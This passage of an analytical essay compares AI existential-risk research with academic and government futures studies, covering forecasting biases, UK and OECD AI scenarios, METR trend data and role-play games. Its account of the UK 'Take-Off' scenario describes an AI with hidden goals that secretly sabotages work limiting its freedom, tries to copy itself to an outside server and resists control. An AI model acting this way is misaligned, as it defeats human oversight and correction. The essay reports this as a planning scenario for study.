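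The AI existential risk community has its own accounts of an unsexy AI catastrophe. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which AI gets steadily better at pursuing measurable goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, while people lose the ability to correct it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extended the idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, that dependence ends and people lose much of their influence.

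This could happen without any AI rebelling. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, and little from taxing wages, would have less reason to fear a strike and more reason to listen to the companies. Voters could still object, but they might get their news and advice from the companies' systems. Each of these changes would make the others harder to reverse.

The charge that strategists ignore social conditions is too broad, because Kulveit and his colleagues study vulnerability without calling it that. The charge applies better to the main policy proposals of 2026. Even under Plan A, which is meant to share AI's power widely, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such a society could be safe from a sudden takeover and still be badly exposed to the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit's group describes.

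Strategists could start to close this gap by measuring how long a hospital, bank or town council could keep working without AI, much as METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. The figures would probably change little from year to year, so people could easily ignore them and the work would be hard to fund.

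## What existential risk researchers say futures studies misses

Existential risk researchers have written very little about futures studies by name. They criticise futurists in general, vivid stories about the future, and predictions that nobody can check, so readers have to judge how far each complaint applies to the academic field. Several of the complaints also apply to AI forecasters.

### Why details make a story less likely

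A health ministry might receive a scenario for 2035 in which AI keeps improving, hospitals adopt it widely, they stop hiring junior doctors, the doctors strike, and the government restricts AI in hospitals. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still expect the scenario to come true, even though it probably won't.

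Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, says that the conjunction fallacy affects "futurological forecasts". People commit this fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone. His best evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that Russia would invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although the two events can't both happen unless the suspension does.

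Yudkowsky also cites a study of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. They would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance that covered the whole trip.

A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Yudkowsky speak on the subject, objected that "Plausible does not mean probable". The distinction is fair, but Tversky and Kahneman had asked their forecasters for probabilities.

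People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Human extinction could happen in many ways, but Yudkowsky writes that for a futurist, "disjunctions make for an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". He prefers defences against many threats to defences against one vivid threat. Futurists who look for policies that hold up in several scenarios give much the same advice.

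In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom described a related problem that he called "good-story bias". People learn what seems realistic partly from films and novels, so they may overrate futures that would make a good story. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. His warning applied to everyone who thinks about the future, including his own colleagues. The bias could inflate fears of an AI takeover, because a war against rebellious machines is a familiar plot. It could also lead people to neglect the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit's group describes, because it is less dramatic.

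Multiplying steps can mislead people as well. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who break a story into stages often forget that getting through one stage makes the next more likely, and that other routes may lead to the same result. In the hospital story, if the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 65% chance instead of 33%.

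### The futurists' reply

Futurists can answer that a scenario is a way to test a plan, not a forecast. The UK government left likelihoods out of scope in its AI scenarios and asked readers to suspend disbelief to some extent. Similarly, the organisers of a fire drill may assume that a fire starts in the kitchen on a Tuesday morning, and nobody complains that this exact fire is improbable.

The reply is good as long as readers use the scenario only as a test. It fails if the scenario raises their estimate of the odds, as happened with Tetlock's experts after they worked through stories about Canada. Authors could reduce this danger by saying which steps a finding depends on. If the ministry's staffing plan already fails when AI keeps improving and hospitals adopt it, the relevant probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, whether or not the strike happens.

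The AI existential risk community now writes detailed scenarios, so it can hardly object to them in principle. *AI 2027* has far more plot than most foresight scenarios, but readers can check it against its authors' separate forecasts, which most foresight teams don't provide.

### Claims that nobody can score

Forecasters also complain that people can't get better at making claims unless they find out whether their claims were right. A weather forecaster learns within a few months whether she tends to exaggerate, but a futurist who writes that AI "could transform" health care by 2030 never does, because that claim can't turn out to be wrong.

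Forecasters usually aim this complaint at pundits and at experts who speak vaguely. Wendell Bell, himself a futurist, made the clearest version of it against futures studies when he called for futurists to try to falsify their own claims. The complaint also applies to forecasts of AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from failed past predictions.

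Scenario writers could make their scenarios easier to check by attaching measurements to each one. The UK government tells officials to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future they were heading for, but mostly leaves them to choose the measurements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, included numbers in its AI scenarios, and some of those numbers can already be checked.

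### Whether the field overlooked advanced AI

Existential risk researchers could also complain that futures studies missed the most important subject, AGI. Nobody seems to have counted how often the field's main journals discussed AGI before 2022. A useful count would have to include older terms such as "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", and compare the futures journals with economics or public policy journals, which may have discussed AGI no more often.

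Even without a count, counterexamples are easy to find. In the 1960s, RAND's automation panel considered the possibility that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Bostrom's 1998 article in a futures journal was about how long it would take to build superintelligence. In 2011, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a survey by Seth Baum and two colleagues on when human-level AI would arrive. *Futures* ran a 2017 article by the forecasting scholar Spyros Makridakis on the coming AI revolution and a 2019 article by Alexey Turchin on catastrophically dangerous AI.

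Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) partly for futures researchers. They said futures research lacked a framework for discussing visions of advanced AI, which differed widely, and cited Turchin and Makridakis as examples. They thought arguments about whether AI would become humanlike distracted people from its effects on society, so they proposed three levels of transformation. At the first, AI could irreversibly change one important part of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. At the second, it could spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. At the third, it could change human life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

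Futures studies journals did publish work on advanced AI, but much of it came from people close to the existential risk community, such as Bostrom, Baum and Jess Whittlestone, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the future of intelligence. Futurists' own histories of their field barely mention this work. A fairer complaint is that futures studies published work on the subject without making it central to the field. There are exceptions, such as the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists that has worked on how to govern AGI.

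### The official scenarios

Government foresight teams have examined advanced AI more thoroughly than academic futures studies has. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* grew out of work for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts, deliberately left out largely benign scenarios, and warned that some details might soon be out of date.

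To build that first set, the team chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those whose outcomes didn't make sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The UK government published an update in June 2026, with six uncertainties, new evidence and a more hopeful scenario to balance the others.

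| UK scenario for 2030 | Progress in AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Little economic benefit, few jobs lost, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Many countries have strong models, and criminals use them widely |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | An economic boom, with people still overseeing most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Mass job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
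| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and resists control |

Take-Off shows that officials are sometimes willing to describe alarming futures. In it, automated AI research produces rapid self-improvement from 2029. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, and its operators dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing a race with China. The system secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom, and a leaked memo suggests that it has tried to copy itself to an outside server. In the most extreme case, according to the report, it could threaten human existence by 2040.

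The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) also covers very fast progress. In its scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and superintelligence is a variant of the last. It concentrates on what AI systems will be able to do, while the UK scenarios follow the consequences further. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, covers a similar range, from a new AI winter (a period when research and funding dry up) to an intelligence explosion.

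The official teams also consulted people who worry about AI. Hobbs and colleagues spoke to the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the British reviewers included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once an administrator at Bostrom's institute. The UK set covers both fast progress and loss of control, contrary to the complaint that foresight teams overlook them.

### A plateau that was out of date on publication

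The official scenarios have kept up less well with AI. Using information available up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues estimated AI's time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030 for each scenario, starting from a horizon of about two hours and a doubling time of seven months.

The last column below starts from METR's latest figures, which are 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months. A "day" here means 24 hours of work, or three ordinary working days, because the OECD's figures fit its stated method only on that reading.

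| OECD scenario | What happens to the trend | Task length in mid-2030 | When models would reach it on METR's recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Already passed |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | February 2027 |
| Progress Continues | Doubling every seven months | 24 days | March 2028 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | April 2028 or later |

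The Progress Stalls scenario was out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. The UK government reports that METR's figure had reached about 12 hours that month, three times the level at which AI stays until 2030 in that scenario. Even the Progress Accelerates scenario implies only about eight to ten hours for November 2026, which is still far too low after allowing for the change in METR's tasks.

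Software is only one of seven kinds of task on the OECD's list, and robots may be improving much more slowly. Progress could also stop tomorrow, although in software it would stop well above the plateau in the paper. To its credit, the paper gives numbers that could turn out wrong, so a planner who uses its four scenarios can see that one needs replacing.

The UK scenarios are harder to check because they are mostly descriptive. In Slow Burn, the most cautious of them, AI outperforms experts at software engineering by 2030 but can't fully automate AI research. In METR's coding tests, models already usually match or beat the skilled people tested. In the middle scenarios, AI does month-long tasks from 2029, while METR's trend points to 2027 or 2028 for tasks that take a working month. The report sensibly warns that METR's tests cover well-defined software work and don't show how quickly businesses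 will adopt AI, so Slow Burn could be right about the economy even if it is too cautious about the technology.

### What the forecasters are missing

METR's tests made it possible to check the OECD's figures, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the tests AI forecasters rely on quickly stop being useful. The top score on a well-known test of expert knowledge rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, and after that most leading models scored too close together for the test to distinguish them. When researchers removed one answer option from the test's questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, so it may have seen the questions in training. A forecaster who had predicted GPT-4's high score would have earned a good Brier score even if the model had partly memorised the answers.

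Lack of independence is another problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its model's results. No outsiders have systematically tried to reproduce the best-known models of AI timelines, which compare the computing power available for AI with that of the brain. Small changes to the assumptions can shift their forecasts by decades, so a mistake in one of these models could mislead many people who rely on it.

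Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and progress will continue, and say that they don't develop a scenario of long stagnation. The official scenario sets do include one. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups and temporarily slows British growth. Such scenarios matter for planning because a government that spent heavily on preparing for AGI could be in trouble if the boom ended before AGI arrived.

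They also think AI forecasting draws on too few disciplines, and want to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers. They don't mention futures scholars, although their report comes from RAND, and they recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and say that even science fiction can help people think about sudden change.

### When every scenario gets equal attention

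Forecasters argue more convincingly that a list of plausible futures doesn't tell a government what to do first. Officials who refuse to discuss odds may end up treating the scenarios as equally likely, and the odds then depend on how each report divides up the future rather than on evidence about AI. Fast progress is one of the UK's five scenarios and one of the OECD's four, so equal weighting gives it a 20% chance in the first report and a 25% chance in the second.

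The UK government suggests that officials might give priority to actions that help in more than one scenario. But counting scenarios can lead to a bad choice. Suppose two programmes cost the same. Better security for government computers would save £1 billion in each of the four scenarios other than Take-Off. An independent way to disconnect AI from the power grid would save £20 billion, but only in Take-Off. If all five scenarios are equally likely, the security programme would save £0.8 billion on average and the disconnection system £4 billion.

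The disconnection system remains the better choice as long as Take-Off has more than about a 5% chance of happening, and officials can't learn from the scenarios whether its chance is that high.

Britain's health department made a judgement of this kind when it adapted the scenarios. It treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it considered the most relevant for testing its policies. That was reasonable given how fast AI has improved, but it sets aside the chance of a slowdown. The department also changed the uncertainty about security from whether AI will "remain controllable" to whether governance can manage risk without harming competitiveness. Take-Off still includes loss of control, but officials who work from the department's list of uncertainties could easily miss it.

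Sarma and colleagues offer a better rule, which is that planners should concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation, even if they seem unlikely. By that rule, planners should give Take-Off far more than a fifth of their attention and give Progress Stalls none until someone rewrites it with a higher plateau.

Sarma and colleagues also say that governments should rethink their assumptions once AI completes software projects that take several weeks, and warn that yearly assessments may be too slow. If METR's recent trend continues, models will complete two-week projects half the time by about May 2027. The British team produced its first scenarios in 2023 and updated them in 2026. If it waits another three years, the next set will appear in 2029, the year Take-Off begins.

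## What happened when the two worked together

Each explanation for the separation implies a different outcome for joint projects. If disagreement over method kept the two sides apart, futurists and AI risk researchers who share a project should soon quarrel about method. If they were apart only because they had different colleagues, employers and journals, they should work well together once they meet.

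A handful of projects since 2017 allow only a rough test of collaboration, because the people who join them are already open to both traditions. Publishing in the same journal doesn't count as working together. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that many papers in the 2018 special issue of *Futures* on existential risk began as talks at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk.

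### Risk researchers imagine their own future

In 2019 Rick Davies, a consultant who evaluates aid programmes, built ParEvo, a website where a group can write several futures at once. The organiser supplies an opening paragraph, and each participant anonymously writes what happens next. Everyone then reads all the versions and adds a paragraph to one of them. Versions that nobody continues end there. After several rounds the group has a branching tree of stories, and the participants say which of the stories that reached the last round they find most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

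*Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Davies's 1998 thesis on how aid agencies learn, which borrowed its theory from evolution. The method therefore came from outside futures studies, although Davies knew the field's journals and wanted an alternative to the usual two-by-two table.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge used ParEvo twice. Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023), in *ParEvo*, give the results.

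| | Governing biological research (2021) | The future of global risk research (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 international experts | 10, mostly early-career risk researchers |
| Rounds | 8 | 8 |
| Paragraphs written | 80 | 77 |
| Stories that survived | 11 | 9 |
| Stories that died out | 20 | 25 |
| First-round versions with surviving descendants | 4 | 2 |

The 2022 exercise is more revealing because the participants were writing about themselves. Existential risk researchers often recommend foresight to other people, but Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, believe that nobody had applied it to the field's own future before. None of the participants seems to have quit over the method, and together they wrote 77 of the 80 paragraphs expected of them.

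Six participants said afterwards that they were surprised the stories included no major catastrophe, even though the people who created them study catastrophes. Three were surprised by how much the stories focused on a few existential risk groups, and three by the dramatic influence of particular individuals.

The way ParEvo works may explain some of this. Participants continue the stories they like, so Bostrom's "good-story bias" can affect every round. Davies and colleagues found that the best single predictor of a story's survival was whether it showed individual researchers changing things. That theme predicted the result correctly 72% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing the more common result. The effect is modest, but it is what one would expect if writers prefer stories with heroes.

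The risk researchers gave up using probabilities and only picked the most and least likely stories. On three stories, some chose "most likely" where others chose "least likely". The organisers could have found out what the disagreement was about by asking for the probability of a few events, such as a disaster that kills a million people within ten years. A probability for a whole eight-paragraph story would have meant little, since every added detail makes the story less probable.

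Beard and colleagues concluded that the field needs ways to resolve its conflicts, plans for what researchers would do in an actual catastrophe, and a way to tell whether it is making progress. These are sensible lessons for a research community, but AI laboratories and governments had little reason to use them. The exercise is also weak evidence of how people who work mainly on AI would respond, because two of the co-authors, Nathaniel Cooke and Luke Kemp, had already criticised how effective altruists think about risk and were therefore easier to win over.

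### Avin's case for role-play

Shahar Avin, also at the Cambridge centre, came to role-play after comparing the other ways of thinking about AI's future. His review of them, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), describes a weakness in each. Fiction reaches the most people, but it has to entertain them, and film-makers prefer robots to software because an audience can see a robot. Experts argue carefully, but their predictions have a poor record, and people who hear them disagree may stop listening to any of them. Surveys record what experts believe but not why.

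Avin wanted more attention for the futures between utopia and disaster. Role-play suits them because it brings together people with different kinds of knowledge and makes them react to each other. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research in which both experts and novices were bad at forecasting what the parties to a conflict would decide, even when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who acted out the conflict forecast the real decisions much better. Futurists seldom make such claims about the accuracy of their methods.

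For about two years Avin and colleagues ran loose games in which players chose their own roles and actions, and a facilitator decided what happened. They told players to be realistic but not timid, and to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. This brought calibration into a futures exercise by letting in unlikely events at roughly the rate they should occur.

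The later game, Intelligence Rising, had more rules. In an early version, eight players played the American and Chinese presidents, their defence ministers, and the chief executives and laboratory heads of Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they negotiated, announced some actions and kept others secret. They also assigned a limited supply of AI "talent" to research or products, and rolled one die for each unit of talent to see whether the work succeeded. A "world chaos" score tracked the instability that AI caused.

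In the early games, players almost always kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. They often needed to cooperate on safety for anyone to reach a good outcome, and cooperation was easier if they started early or faced a common threat. By 2024 the facilitators had run 43 games over four years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) again describes races that destabilise the world and stresses the need for international cooperation.

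Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates" fears of runaway competition. The project supports those fears, but "validates" is too strong a word for evidence from a game. The study relies on what facilitators noticed, and the designers' rules decide some of the results. For example, if a technology requires at least one six and a company can roll once every two years, a company with one die has a 52% chance of getting the technology within eight years, while a company with three dice has an 89% chance. Designers can therefore speed up technological progress in the game by handing out more dice. Avin and colleagues admit that they sped up the timeline, partly to make the game exciting, and say they warn players about this after every game.

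They also admit that every player has a powerful role. Jungk's workshops brought together people who had no experts working for them, but in the eight-player game nobody plays a nurse, a voter or a citizen of any country except America and China. The designers took the idea of rehearsing several futures but dropped the principle that the people affected should help imagine them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, and Harvey DeWeerd of RAND, but neither Jungk nor de Jouvenel. They had found military wargaming and the American tradition of early futures studies, but not the other tradition. Effective altruism's Long Term Future Fund funded them, but they published the study of the 43 games in 2025 in *Futures*, the futurists' own journal, where futurists could read it.

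### Who wanted to play

The game *Intelligence Rising* reached people few academic papers do. CSER lists five versions of the game, including a board game for teaching and a free-form game for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. In 2022 its designers set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to run it. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies and think tanks have played it, according to a Google DeepMind essay that The Living Library reposted.

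Government officials took part in the games, but their departments apparently didn't commission any to help with a decision. An appendix to the 2024 study lists four games for AI companies and none for a government client.

Google DeepMind went further than the other companies and designed its own game, *Science 2030*, with the charity. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes the game, in which players rehearse the next five years of AI in science, including conflicting timelines and incentives. DeepMind presented it in June 2026 with the charity and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, so an AI laboratory and a government agency had both taken up the method. But DeepMind had changed the subject from a race between AI developers to the uses of AI in science, which is a more comfortable subject for the company because it is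 itself in that race.

Governments were also willing to play games about AI risk when a more familiar organisation ran them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in an AI emergency. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, using a RAND method called "The Day After". The officials evidently did not object to acting out the future, and they probably found it easier to accept an invitation from RAND and a government institute than from a small charity. This fits the view that institutions and contacts matter more than method.

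### Putting probabilities on scenarios

Ross Gruetzemacher, who co-designed the game and teaches at a business school, made the most direct attempt to join the two methods. In 2019 he published a "holistic framework" for forecasting transformative AI that drew on forecasting, futures studies and scenario planning. It centres on a technique he called judgmental distillation mapping. Experts first map the technologies that could lead to a very powerful AI system and the routes between them. Forecasters then estimate when each step might happen, and the map combines their estimates into a timeline for planners, who repeat the exercise as the evidence changes.

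Suppose the map shows two routes to AI that does most AI research. One needs better long-term memory (a 50% chance by 2030) and then reliable planning (60% if the memory works), so its chance is 30%. The other needs a single new training method, with a 20% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. A single story about the memory route would leave out the other route, and an official couldn't tell from a bare forecast of 44% that memory research is the thing to watch. The map addresses a complaint from each side by showing both routes and the chance of each step.

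With this technique, experts can only draw routes they have thought of, and each box they add needs another uncertain number. A map of future inventions is also harder to update than METR's time horizons. AI forecasters don't seem to have widely adopted the technique, and mostly rely on trends in computing power and test results, and on websites such as Metaculus.

For a research agenda published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2021, Gruetzemacher and four colleagues also used the Delphi method to ask AI forecasting specialists which questions and techniques they considered most important. The specialists thought statistical methods were the most promising but that other methods could supplement them. One of their priorities was making forecasts useful for action. This difference in emphasis was much milder than the quarrel of the 1960s.

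Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone carried an idea in the other direction with their three levels of transformation. They started from "transformative AI", a term that Karnofsky had used in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research, for AI that would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They added the condition that no motivated group could undo the change in practice. Their paper later appeared in *Futures*, so the term reached a futures studies journal without anyone having to settle whether the future can be predicted.

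### Five hundred combinations

The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels had colleagues in both fields when it wrote its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Some of its staff had done foresight work in the European Union's institutions. The Centre studied scenarios from Shell and the UN's climate panel, as well as Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". It exchanged ideas with the AI Futures Project, which was then preparing *AI 2027*, and joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group started by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, whose members met regularly to criticise each other's drafts.

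The team began with 25 factors that could change an important decision about AI and cut them to nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including America, China and the European Union, sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the types using comments from outside experts.

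This is a standard foresight technique, and the British government also used a version of it, but the questions came largely from AI risk research. They cover alignment, misuse, freely available models and an arms race. The team removed public hostility to AI, a world economic crisis and mass unemployment from the list of core factors because it saw them as causes or effects of the others. Removing them keeps the number of combinations manageable, but it also gives less attention to the social conditions that futurists care about.

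The team published no probabilities, but it still had to judge them, since ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. It called an American–Chinese arms race without AI that speeds up research unrealistic, reasoning that governments wouldn't give AI such priority without the faster research. Fisher and Severini would have reason to object, since they argue that rivals may race merely because they believe AGI is coming. If the team had published a probability for that pair, readers could see how confident it was and disagree.

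The team also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers. It said it hadn't excluded these futures for being unlikely. This choice is reasonable in a planning exercise, as long as nobody later treats the number of disaster scenarios as evidence that freely available models usually lead to disaster.

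The scenarios show that AI forecasters and foresight practitioners can help each other without agreeing on a single method. The centre wrote them for policymakers, but no law or government plan is publicly known to be based on them.

### From a Delphi study to the United Nations

The project that came closest to governments was the Millennium Project, which the futurists Theodore Gordon, of RAND's 1964 Delphi study, and Jerome Glenn co-founded in 1996. To study how to govern AGI, it first put 22 questions to 55 experts and thought leaders from America, China, Europe and elsewhere. It then turned their answers into possible rules for developers, governments, the United Nations and users, along with several models of global governance.

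More than 200 people from dozens of countries rated these proposals in a real-time Delphi study. In this version of the method, which Gordon helped invent, participants see the group's current answers as soon as they log in and can change their own at any time instead of waiting for the next round. The Future of Life Institute, part of the AI existential risk community, helped pay for the work.

Glenn then chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel's members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre. In May 2025 they recommended a special session of the Assembly on AGI, an observatory to track progress towards it, an international scheme for certifying safe systems, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

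A futurist and some of the best-known people in AI risk had therefore agreed on a detailed programme. The futurists brought long experience of the UN and a method for consulting hundreds of people, while the risk researchers brought technical authority and the argument that AGI needs different rules from ordinary AI. It probably helped that the panel members only had to agree that governments should prepare, not on a date or a probability. The futurists also gave something up, because the panel argued in its report for urgent action on one possible development instead of comparing several futures.

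The former presidents can advise the Assembly but can't call a session or create an agency. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. Governments had already committed to both in September 2024, so neither can be credited to the former presidents' panel.

### An Oxford researcher in Stockholm

After the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, Anders Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which grew out of the politics of Jungk and Galtung's time. In 1971 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, asked a committee led by the minister Alva Myrdal to consider what the country should do about futures research. The committee didn't want to leave the subject to the armed forces and big companies of larger countries. It published its report, *To Choose a Future*, in 1972, and the next year the government opened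 a Secretariat for Futures Studies attached to the prime minister's office. Lars Ingelstam, an early member of the World Futures Studies Federation, ran it. The secretariat became today's independent institute in 1987.

Sandberg works at the institute's Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. The unNatural Selection podcast episode *Intelligence Eats Reality* lists his subjects there as unlikely but severe disasters, human enhancement, future technologies and the very distant future. He worked on all of these in Oxford. The centre is young and doesn't yet seem to have produced a well-known study that combines Oxford's methods with those of futures studies.

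On the podcast, Sandberg describes forecasting as a way to explore possible futures and find out what people can do now to reach a better one. His example is a ship's captain who forecasts a collision with an iceberg and changes course, which makes the forecast wrong. Dator could have said the same, but Sandberg had defended keeping the future open before he moved to Stockholm, so he can't have learned the idea there.

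The institute had also changed since Myrdal's day, becoming a centre for social science and philosophy. From 2014 its director was Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher known for his work on population ethics, which underlies Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". Sandberg, who is Swedish and took his doctorate at Stockholm University, was returning to the city to work among philosophers already interested in many of the questions studied at Oxford.
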